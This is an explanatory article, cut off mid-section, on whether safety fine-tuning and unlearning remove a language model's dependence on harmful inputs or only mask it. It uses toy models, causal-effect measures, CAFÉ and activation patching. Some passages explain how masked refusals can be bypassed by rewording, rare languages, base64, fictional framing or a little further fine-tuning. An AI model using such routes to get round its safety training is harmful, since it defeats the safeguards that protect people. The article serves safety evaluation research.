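# Whether safety fine-tuning and unlearning remove a model's dependence on its inputs or only rescale it

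## What safety fine-tuning and unlearning do, and the question about them

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model refuse or avoid harmful requests. Machine unlearning is further training, or direct editing of a model's weights, that aims to make the model lose chosen knowledge or abilities, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or the ability to help build a biological weapon. Both change the text a model produces, but researchers disagree about what else they change. A model that used to explain how to grow a pathogen and now declines may have lost whatever linked the topic to the explanation, or the link may still be there but be overridden by something stronger.

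### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Today's models are mostly transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out step by step. The model first looks up a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network), which works on each position by itself. If $x_{l-1}$ is the stream entering layer $l$ at some position, and $X_{l-1}$ collects the streams at that position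 and all earlier ones, then

$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(X_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}}).$$

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

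Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum with one term from every attention head, one from every MLP and one from the original token vector. (Models also rescale the stream between blocks, so the terms add up exactly only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed.) Much of the dispute is about this sum. If one component adds 6 to a token's logit and another subtracts 8, the output reflects only their total of −2, and the 6 can't be inferred from it.

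An MLP is itself a sum. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each vector $k_i$ acts as a pattern detector, because the dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the stream matches the pattern. The nonlinear function $f$ turns this dot product into a coefficient $m_i$, which multiplies a value vector $v_i$. The coefficients change with every input, while the value vectors are part of the weights and stay fixed. A term $m_i v_i$ multiplies the probability of token $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the unembedding vector for $w$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has about 36,000 value vectors, and one of them raises the probabilities of "coffee", "tea",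 "soda" and "sushi".

Geva and colleagues also raised the coefficients of just ten such terms in GPT-2, which cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. They erased nothing, so whatever the rest of the network had stored about toxic language was still in the weights.

### What the training rewards

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) divide the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text and picks up most of its knowledge and abilities. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and give plausible answers. At this point the model will attempt any task it can do, including harmful ones, so developers add safety fine-tuning, which trains it towards responses that people judge safe.

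The plainest version is supervised safety fine-tuning. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y^p$ the preferred response, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ for the average over the fine-tuning data $D$. Training looks for the weights that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_D\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^p \mid x)\big].$$

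The quantity in brackets is the cross-entropy loss. It is near zero when the model assigns the preferred response a probability close to one, and it grows as that probability falls.

Other methods also use a less preferred response $y^l$, such as a set of working instructions. For some years the usual way to learn from such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback: fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss could do the work of both steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves

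$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_D\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^p \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_0$. Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since this stage began. The loss falls as the preferred response's fraction grows relative to the other's, and each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

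Unlearning, in the form that Jain and colleagues (2024) study next to these two, keeps the supervised loss and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_D\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^p \mid x) + \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)\big].$$

The first term rewards the preferred answer. The second term, weighted by the positive number $\gamma$, keeps falling as the unwanted answer becomes less likely.

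All three formulas depend only on the model's outputs. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on the training prompts therefore get the same loss, even if one model has stopped using some feature of the prompt (such as its topic or harmfulness) and the other still uses it but has learned to offset its effect. The objective does not favour either model, though the way training searches through possible weights may.

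### Forget sets and retain sets

When the aim is to take out knowledge rather than to teach refusals, developers usually work with a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the ideal precisely: the model should behave as if it had trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would achieve this by definition, but for a large model it costs too much. A model that never saw the forget set, which serves as the yardstick for removal, is a reference model. (DPO papers give the same name to the frozen copy $\pi_0$, which is a different thing: it has seen everything.)

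The TOFU benchmark uses biographies of 200 invented authors. A model that has learned all 200 must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and a researcher can compare it with a second copy fine-tuned without those authors, which takes little compute. Hazardous knowledge allows no such easy comparison. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set consists of papers and documents on dangerous topics, and the retain set is Wikitext, a body of general text. Success is again measured from the model's outputs, as low accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and steady accuracy on the general test MMLU.

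Three methods are common. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the next-token loss on the forget set, and if it runs for long it tends to damage the whole model until it outputs gibberish. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, is DPO without the preferred answer. It makes the forget-set response less likely than it was under $\pi_0$, and its effect weakens on examples that the model has already unlearned. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps its activations on retain-set text close to their original values. RMU therefore does train on something inside the model, but this doesn't establish whether it also removes what the weights store.

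### Two models that refuse the same request

Suppose a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen. We subtract the logit of an opening that complies from the logit of an opening that refuses, and treat the model as refusing whenever the difference is positive. The numbers below are invented.

| Contribution to the difference | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing lean towards refusal | +1 | +1 | +1 |
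| Effect of the pathogen topic | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Counterweight from safety training | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Total | −5, complies | +1, refuses | +3, refuses |
| Total if new wording cuts the counterweight to +2 | −5, complies | +1, refuses | −3, complies |

Model A refuses because the topic no longer pushes it towards answering. In Model B, the topic pushes towards answering exactly as strongly as before, but the opposing influence towards refusal is now stronger. B looks safer on the tested request because it refuses by a wider margin. But if the request is reworded so that it only partly triggers the influence towards refusal, B gives the instructions.

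Such rewordings exist. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), a survey of open problems, notes that fine-tuning happens mostly in English and often carries over to other languages, but can fail unpredictably on less common languages or on text in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. A developer can test only some of the prompts that users will write. Knowing that a model behaves like A would give some reason to trust it on the rest.

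Models A and B also differ in how later training affects them, which matters because many developers release model weights or let customers fine-tune their models. An update can undo Model B's refusal by shrinking the counterweight by a few points, and this might happen by accident while the model is learning something unrelated. Model A would have to relearn the lost connection. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can sometimes rebuild an ability from harmless knowledge it kept, so the contrast is less clear in practice than in the table. An ability that comes back was therefore not necessarily there all along, and how quickly it comes back matters a good deal.

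We also should not expect safety fine-tuning to remove every dependence on harmful content, because a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must be using harmfulness somewhere. Recognizing harm and producing a refusal are separate steps, so training could change either one without the other. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. To determine whether a model still depends on a feature, we need to specify which output we mean and define dependence more strictly than the table does.

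### How the question arose

Two older texts framed the debate. They are now dated because later work has measured some of what they left as open questions.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, asked what has happened when a model stops showing an ability after fine-tuning. They offered three possible explanations:

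- Fine-tuning has transformed the ability. The old computation still runs, and a small learned addition changes its result, for example by negating it.
- Fine-tuning has deleted the ability altogether.
- Fine-tuning has amplified another ability that also suits the prompt, and this one now displaces the first.

Model A fits deletion. Model B is closest to displacement, although a transformation could produce the same refusal, and the refusal alone isn't enough to distinguish them. In a study of small synthetic networks, fine-tuning mostly produced a small learned addition, called a "wrapper". The study concerned fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, often by a factor of ten to a thousand, which already gives some reason to expect small changes. Barez and colleagues apply the result more broadly. They write that unlearning by fine-tuning or simple parameter changes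 will "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities", and cite the study as evidence that the underlying patterns are left largely untouched.

In 2024 Anwar and colleagues asked more broadly how far fine-tuning fundamentally changes a model's mechanisms and capabilities. They reported that several groups regarded the change as superficial, a thin wrapper around what the model had learned in pretraining. In support of this view, one analysis of output probabilities found that fine-tuning had shifted only a small fraction of tokens, mostly those that carry safety disclaimers and conversational style. But another finding was that fine-tuning can sometimes add a capability that the base model lacked, so perhaps it can remove one too. Earlier research gave some reason to expect this, since neural networks that learn a new task often lose an old one ("catastrophic forgetting"). Large pretrained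 language models, however, turned out to resist such forgetting. When they seemed to have lost a task, a special prompt or a little fine-tuning brought it back.

Nobody could say why. The existing explanations came mostly from studies of vision models and of small or medium language models fine-tuned for particular tasks, and Anwar and colleagues doubted how far they applied to large language models. They left open how far pretraining fixes the concepts a model uses and whether fine-tuning can fundamentally change them.

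## What counts as removing, adding or rescaling a dependence

Real models don't come with a list of every contribution to their output, as Models A and B did, so a definition of dependence has to rest on something a researcher can change and observe. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) base their definition on changes to the input. They developed it for image classifiers, but it fits any network that assigns labels to inputs.

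### Features, interventions and invariances

In this account, a generator $G$ turns a list of latent features, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$, into each input and its correct label, $(x, y) = G(z)$. For a photograph, the features might include the object's shape and the background. For a request to a chatbot, they might include its topic, language and tone. Lubana and colleagues assume that the features vary independently and that no two lists give the same input, so one can in principle work out the features from the input. Ordinary text fits neither assumption well, since topic and tone tend to go together and nobody has a complete list of features.

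A unit intervention $A_i^{\alpha}$ sets feature $i$ to the value $\alpha$ and leaves the other features alone. This gives a counterfactual input,

$$\mathcal{E}(x; A_i^{\alpha}) = G_X\big(A_i^{\alpha}(G_X^{-1}(x))\big),$$

where $G_X$ is the part of the generator that produces the input. Reading from the inside out, one recovers the features, changes one of them and generates the input again. If the feature is the topic, a question about growing a pathogen might become a question about growing tulips, in the same language and tone.

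A model $f$ is invariant to a feature if such changes do not raise its average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the data $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(D)) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{E}(D; A_i^{\alpha}))\big).$$

Swapping the backgrounds in pictures of planes and cats doesn't change the correct labels. A classifier that tells planes from cats by background therefore does worse after the swap, while one that uses shape does not. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same features.

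By this standard, fine-tuning changes a model's mechanisms only when a feature enters or leaves the set of invariances. That was enough for Lubana and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a classifier had stopped using a misleading cue, but it is too coarse to detect rescaling. If fine-tuning cuts a feature's influence by 90% and the remaining influence can still change the label, the model is not invariant to the feature and counts as unchanged. If the remaining influence is too weak to change any label, the feature counts as gone.

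Average loss can also miss a dependence completely. Suppose a classifier's answer to a yes-or-no question flips whenever a feature $s$ flips, where $s$ is unrelated to the correct answer and is equally often 0 and 1. The classifier is right half the time, and it is still right half the time if we randomize $s$, so it counts as invariant to a feature that affects all its answers. This can't happen with a model that is nearly always right, which is the case Lubana and colleagues mainly study. But unlearning aims for high loss on the forget set. If a model scores at chance on a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, an unchanged average score is weak evidence that its answers ignore a feature.

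### Size and sign

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) offers a measure that has both a size and a sign. For a feature $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the effect on the output is

$$\Delta_C = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=0)].$$

The $do$ means that we set the feature to this value rather than select inputs that already have it. The ratio of the effect after training to the effect before training is 1 if the effect is unchanged, 0.1 if a tenth of it remains, 0 if it no longer appears in the output, and negative if it has reversed.

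A dependence can also reverse sign. When Lubana and colleagues left out one part of a method for breaking a classifier's reliance on a cue, the classifier sometimes became anti-correlated with the cue. *CEBaB* (2022), which applies causal concept effects to language models, also defines an absolute version that keeps only the size of an effect. This version would show no change if a feature's effect went from +2 to −2.

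The average effect can also be zero when the output still depends on $s$. If $s$ adds 2 to the output for polite requests and subtracts 2 for rude ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the effects cancel on average. *CEBaB* defines an individual effect as the difference in output when one concept in one text is changed and everything else about how the text was produced stays the same. A claim of removal requires these individual effects, or at least the average of their absolute values, to be small.

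### A toy model and five ways to change it

Let $s$ be 1 if a request concerns a pathogen and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the request is polite. Before training, the logit difference between answering and refusing is

$$y = 2s + b,$$

so that higher values now favour answering. The topic has an effect of 2 whether or not the request is polite. After training, the model might be any of these:

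| After training | Kind of change | Effect of $s$ | Ratio to before | What would restore the old effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2s + b$ | rescaled | 0.2 | 0.1 | making one weight ten times larger |
| $b$ | removed | 0 | 0 | learning the connection again |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 3) + b$ | suppressed below a threshold | 0 | 0 | changing one bias from −3 to 0 |
| $2s - 2r + b$ | cancelled | 0 | 0 | switching off $r$, a second detector that copies $s$ |
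| $2s - 4h + b$ | effect of $h$ added | 2 | 1 | nothing, since the effect of $s$ is intact |

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the suppressed model, the topic still contributes its 2, but the bias of −3 lowers the sum to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Raising the bias to −1 would restore half of the effect, and raising it to 0 would restore all of it. The removed, suppressed and cancelled models give the same output for all four combinations of $s$ and $b$, so no test that only sets these two features to 0 or 1 and reads off $y$ can distinguish them.

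In the last row, $h$ is 1 if the user states an intention to do harm. The original model's output did not depend on $h$, and the new model subtracts 4 when $h$ is 1. Developers want roughly this kind of added dependence from safety fine-tuning, so that the model refuses someone who says they want to spread the pathogen but still answers a vaccine researcher. The ratio for $h$ is undefined because the effect before training was zero, so one has to report the two effects (0 and −4) instead.

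*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) divides the results of unlearning in a similar way. After behavioral suppression, standard prompts no longer elicit the knowledge, though it may still be in the weights. Representation-level attenuation also weakens the knowledge in the model's internal representations. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to a reference model, which none of the families of methods in the survey achieved. The suppressed and cancelled toy models would both count as behavioral suppression. The rescaled one is closest to attenuation but matches it only loosely, because a network can keep a strong internal representation of a topic while giving it a small weight in the output.

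### Logits and probabilities

The toy model measures effects in logits, and measuring them on another scale can lead to a very different conclusion. Suppose that a model has only two possible openings, an answer and a refusal. The probability of answering is then $\sigma(y)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A feature worth 2 logits moves this probability from $\sigma(0) = 0.50$ to $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. If training adds a constant offset of −10 and changes nothing else, the feature is still worth 2 logits, but it moves the probability only from $\sigma(-10) = 0.00005$ to $\sigma(-8) = 0.0003$.

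Training does not change the feature's effect in logits. Both before and after training, the feature multiplies the odds of answering by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. But its effect on the probability of answering is about 1,300 times smaller after training, so a researcher who looked only at probabilities would report that training had almost entirely removed the dependence.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, usually prefer the logit difference. Each logit is a sum of contributions, so a component can easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Yes-or-no measures, such as whether the model refused, are cruder still. They miss any effect that does not cross the threshold, and they can make one contribution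 among many look decisive because it happened to push the total across.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a real case of the problem in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and one attention head, 11.10, works against the correct name. They added this head's normal output to runs on altered sentences, where the name's average probability was already only 0.03, so the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The head lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean, but the logit difference did detect the head. When they altered the sentences more heavily, the probability started at 0.0005. They then could not detect either of the two heads known to work against the correct name using probabilities,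 but could still detect both using the logit difference.

The overall scale of logits can differ from model to model, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out. If training halved every logit, the toy model would become $s + 0.5b$. The ratio for $s$ would be 0.5, but so would the ratio for politeness, so the change would not be specific to the topic. In the rescaled model of the table, $b$ keeps its full effect, so the change is specific to $s$. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference also moves when a change indiscriminately damages the model and flattens its output. Gradient ascent can cause this kind of damage, so a small effect of the forgotten topic is little evidence of a topic-specific change unless the effects of unrelated features have stayed about the same.

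*Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports both logits and probabilities because they give complementary information. A developer who wants to know how often a deployed model will answer dangerous questions needs the probability. But with the offset of −10, anyone who finds a wording or a small weight update that adds 9 to the logit difference can restore almost all of the topic's effect on the probability, and the developer can see that risk only in the logits.

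### Effects that cancel

In the cancelled model, $2s - 2r + b$, the topic reaches the output along two paths: one directly and one through the detector $r$. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, showed how to define the effect that travels along a chosen set of paths, even in nonlinear systems. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, gives the formulas. The total effect lets $r$ respond to the change in $s$ as it normally would. The natural direct effect changes $s$ but keeps $r$ at the value it had before. The natural indirect effect does the reverse: $s$ stays at 0, and $r$ takes the value it would have had if $s$ were 1. For the toy model,

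$$\text{total} = (2 - 2 + b) - b = 0,$$
$$\text{direct} = (2 - 0 + b) - b = 2,$$
$$\text{indirect} = (0 - 2 + b) - b = -2.$$

If the detector misses a request about a pathogen ($s = 1$, $r = 0$), the request gets the full push of 2 towards an answer.

Here the path effects add up to the total, but they may not when features interact. Suppose $r$ switches off the topic's contribution instead of subtracting from it, so that $y = 2s(1 - r) + b$. The total effect is still 0 and the direct effect is still 2, but the indirect effect is now 0, because when $s$ is 0 there is no contribution for $r$ to switch off. Measuring only the indirect effect would therefore miss the safeguard.

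Cancellation is an old problem in causal inference. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) illustrates it with a 1976 example by Hesslow. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects are equally strong, thrombosis will be equally common among people who take the pill and people who don't. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that two connected variables can show zero covariance either because a coefficient is zero or because the contributions of several paths cancel. These correspond to the removed and cancelled toy models.

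Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that no such cancellation occurs, an assumption known as faithfulness. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that exact cancellation requires the coefficients to satisfy an equation such as $c = -ab$, and the solutions take up zero volume in the space of all possible coefficients. This justification is weak for a fine-tuned network because it treats the coefficients as if they were picked at random. Fine-tuning moves the weights towards low loss, and the loss may well be lowest where two paths cancel. The cancellation also doesn't need to be exact. Paths with effects of 2 and −1.95 leave a total effect of 0.05, and near-cancellations like this take up nonzero volume.

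Opposing contributions are common in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, the negative contributions to the predicted token's logit outweighed the positive ones by a median factor of seven. A model can still predict that token because only its logit relative to the others matters. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token, and that when one attention layer was disabled, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution, so a component that directly adds 1 logit might appear to add only 0.3 when it is disabled. None of this work studied safety training or established that any particular feature's effect cancels, but mechanisms for cancellation clearly exist before safety training begins.

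### Why changing one feature at a time is not enough

A model can be invariant to each of two unit interventions without being invariant to both together, so researchers can't rely on testing features one by one. Lubana and colleagues state the opposite in a proposition that is false as written.

Let the model's output be $f = s \cdot t$, where $s$ and $t$ are each 0 or 1. The correct output is always 0, and in the data $s$ and $t$ are both always 0, so the model makes no errors. If we set only $s$ or only $t$ to 1, the output is still 0, so by the definition the model is invariant to both features. But if we set both to 1, the output is 1, which is wrong.

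The example meets the paper's assumptions. Two features that never vary are technically independent, and if the input is the pair $(s, t)$, one can read both features from it. The paper states no restriction limiting interventions to feature values found in the fine-tuning data, so a feature that is always 0 there can still be set to 1. A test with that restriction would also be of little help against new attacks.

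The trouble is in the proof, which runs as follows:

$$f(\mathcal{E}(x; \{A_s, A_t\})) = f(\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{E}(x; A_t); A_s)) = f(\mathcal{E}(x; A_t)) = f(x).$$

The second equality uses invariance to $s$ at an input where $t$ has already changed. The definition guarantees invariance only on the original data, where $t$ is 0, and once $t$ is 1, changing $s$ takes the output from 0 to 1. The proof also infers equal outputs from equal average losses, although equal outputs are a stronger condition. Redefining invariance to mean that changing the feature never changes the output, whatever the other features' values, fixes both problems. Then $s \cdot t$ is not invariant to $s$, and the proposition holds. However, the new definition removes the saving in effort, because with ten yes-or-no features, one would have to check each of them against $2^9 = 512$ settings of the other nine.

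According to the second half of the proposition, a model that is not invariant to one of the features cannot be invariant to changing both together. The proof covers only models that are invariant to the other feature. If a model depends on both, the effects may cancel. For example, if $f = s - t$, changing both features from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0.

For safety testing, $s$ might be a dangerous topic and $t$ a fictional framing. A model could refuse plain questions about pathogens, write harmless fiction, and give dangerous instructions only when a user asks for them as part of a story. The opposite pattern also occurs, where either of two features can trigger a refusal on its own. If a request has both and a tester removes one, the model still refuses, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the removed feature had no influence. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two patterns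 among a network's internal components and call them AND gates and OR gates.

Some evidence suggests that joint effects in real networks differ from the sum of the separate effects. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL altered factual prompts and restored the original activations of several neighbouring MLP layers at once. At its peak, the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. This experiment concerned layers rather than input features, but it is another reason not to treat the sum of single tests as a complete measure.

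### What a verdict has to state

The same model can count as changed or unchanged depending on four choices, one of which is the output to measure. The offset of −10 leaves the input's effect on the logit unchanged but nearly eliminates its effect on the probability. The output could also be, for example, a probe's reading of whether the model represents a request as harmful.

A claim about dependence also needs to state the range of inputs it covers. Suppose $s$ takes graded values that measure how heavily a request deals with pathogens. The output of the suppressed model, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 3) + b$, doesn't change with $s$ up to $s = 1.5$, but at $s = 2$ the topic adds 1 to it. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) argues for graded interventions on similar grounds, comparing them to drug trials, in which different doses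 can have different effects. Agreement between models on one range of inputs is also poor evidence that they agree on another. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, describes a simulation in which a small neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees made almost identical predictions on the original range of synthetic data. Their predictions differed substantially outside that range, as did their estimates of how the output responds to small changes in an input.

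A third choice is the level of description. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, the cancelled model has lost its dependence on the topic, but at the level of components it has lost nothing and gained a second path. Neither description is wrong, but a very detailed one can make every pair of models look different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 attention heads per layer to carry out the same abstract program. Their weights differ greatly, but they work in the same way at the level of the program.

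Finally, measured effects are almost never exactly zero, so a claim of removal needs a tolerance. The rescaled toy model has a remaining effect of 0.2, which counts as removal under a tolerance of 0.25 and as rescaling under a tolerance of 0.1. Causal researchers face the same issue with faithfulness. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* describes a stricter version, $\lambda$-strong faithfulness, which requires the correlation between any two connected variables to exceed a minimum size $\lambda$, because a finite sample can't reliably distinguish a tiny correlation from none. A tolerance should likewise be larger than the measurement error. If a feature's effect varies by about 1 logit from prompt to prompt, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1, so showing that the effect is below 0.01 would take far more prompts.

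Unlearning research has a formal tolerance of its own. Let $U$ be the model that an unlearning method produces and $R$ the reference model. Both are random, since training involves chance. In the version that Shankar and colleagues give, for every set $\tau$ of possible models,

$$\Pr(U \in \tau) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(R \in \tau) + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a closer match. This condition applies to the training procedure, so examining a single finished model can't verify it. But it suggests that the target for a feature's effect should be its effect in the reference model, not zero. The reference model may respond slightly differently to questions about pathogens, say by 0.3 logits, because of what it learned from ordinary biology texts. An unlearned model with an effect of 0.3 would then match the reference, and pushing the effect to zero would also remove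 harmless knowledge.

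## Tests that intervene on inputs and on internal activations

Telling the removed, suppressed and cancelled toy models apart requires either unusual prompts or access to their internals. Prompt tests are a sensible place to start because they need only the model's outputs and show whether any effect is left to explain.

### Matched prompts

A researcher can run two requests that differ only in topic, one about growing a pathogen and one about growing tulips, through the model before and after training. Each time, the researcher records the logit difference $y$ between answering and refusing for both requests and subtracts the tulip value from the pathogen value. If the result is 2 before training and 0.2 after, training has rescaled the effect of the topic. The same procedure detects dependences that training adds. For example, a stated intention to do harm might have no effect on $y$ before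 training and lower it by 4 afterwards.

The choice of pair determines which feature the test measures. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Changing it to "The Louvre is in" varies the landmark, while translating it into Italian varies the language and keeps the fact. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, so if both requests are in English, the pair can't show whether the model's refusal depends on the request being in English.

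When the measured effect is zero, removal, suppression and cancellation all remain possible. Testing more varied prompts can narrow the possibilities. The suppressed toy model responds to requests that deal heavily enough with pathogens ($s$ above 1.5), and the cancelled one responds to any wording that its detector $r$ misses. Finding such a prompt rules out removal, but failing to find one doesn't establish removal, because the search may have missed one.

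### CAFÉ and effects that travel through other inputs

Changing one feature and freezing the rest can also miss a dependence. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. After the model unlearns the borrower's location, changing the location alone no longer affects the prediction. But moving house also changes the borrower's commuting distance, which the model still uses.

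CAFÉ tests for this using only the model's predictions. The tester supplies a graph of which input features depend on the target feature, and CAFÉ learns from data how each of them responds. For each test case $x$, it then

1. sets the target to two different values, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$;
2. recomputes the features that depend on it, keeping whatever is peculiar to this case (a commute 4 km longer than the location would predict stays 4 km longer);
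3. queries the model $M$ on both versions and takes the difference.

The remaining influence is the average size of this difference over the test cases $T$:

$$I(M) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\big|M(x_{\theta_1}) - M(x_{\theta_0})\big|.$$

The model passes if $I(M)$ is below a tolerance chosen in advance. To help locate a failure, one further probe freezes everything except the target, and another recomputes only the features along one path.

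Mazhar and Galhotra evaluated CAFÉ mainly on Insurance and ALARM, two benchmark networks of 27 and 37 variables whose true mechanisms are public. They trained small neural networks on data from each and applied four unlearning methods. Their main score is the share of feature pairs that a test ranks correctly by remaining influence, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the four methods, CAFÉ scored 0.92 on Insurance and 0.93 on ALARM, against at most 0.71 for existing checks. On each network, it also flagged all 60 models that still used the target feature and none of the 15 that did not. SHAP, a standard score of each input's contribution to a prediction, missed every model retrained without the target feature's column, although 84% of the feature's influence on Insurance and 93% on ALARM remained through other features.

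These results depend on the graph. Adding one false link to it made CAFÉ flag 93% of the clean Insurance models and 80% of the clean ALARM models. CAFÉ's standard is also stricter than the usual one for unlearning, because a model retrained from scratch without the target can fail it. On real census data, retraining without the column for sex left an estimated 94% of sex's influence in place, much of it through a column that records "husband" or "wife".

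CAFÉ can reveal cancellation between paths that run through separate input features. In a constructed case, two such paths carried effects of +0.53 and −0.50, so a model that relied heavily on the target would have passed a test of the combined effect with a tolerance of 0.05. CAFÉ can't reveal the cancellation in the cancelled toy model, because the opposing detector $r$ is inside the network and no recomputation of the inputs separates it from $s$.

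Mazhar and Galhotra say that adapting the method to text remains an open problem because it is hard to specify which other content an edit should change. Suppose a request about a pathogen also mentions a biosafety cabinet, and a tester changes the topic to tulips. The request becomes odd if the cabinet stays in, but removing it makes the original and edited prompts differ in two ways.

### Why a gradient is not enough

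Dependence concerns how the output changes when a feature goes from one value to another. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input or activation, so it describes only tiny changes around one point. Gradients do take less computation than interventions, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all inputs and activations.

Let $f(s) = \sigma(10s - 5)$. At $s = 1$ the function has flattened out and its slope is only 0.07, yet switching $s$ to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.007. The slope can also be large when the switch has no effect. For example, $f(s) = s(1-s)$ has a slope of 1 at $s = 0$, but its output is 0 at both $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. In the suppressed toy model, the slope with respect to $s$ is 0 at $s = 1$ and 2 at $s = 2$.

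Attribution patching is a fast approximation to the activation patching described next, and it has the same problem. As described in *Conversations* (2025), it multiplies the difference between two runs' activations by the gradient in one of the runs. For the suppressed model, going from $s = 0$ to $s = 2$ raises the output by 1, but the slope at $s = 0$ gives an estimate of $2 \times 0 = 0$. Such estimates are useful for choosing where to look in a large model, provided that the researcher then makes the actual change. The same caution applies to gradient-based scores of how much each prompt token influences an unlearned model's answer.

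### Activation patching

Activation patching changes something inside the network instead of the prompt. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a destination prompt but overwrites one activation with the saved one. The rest of the network computes as usual. Zhang and Nanda express the result as the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch restores:

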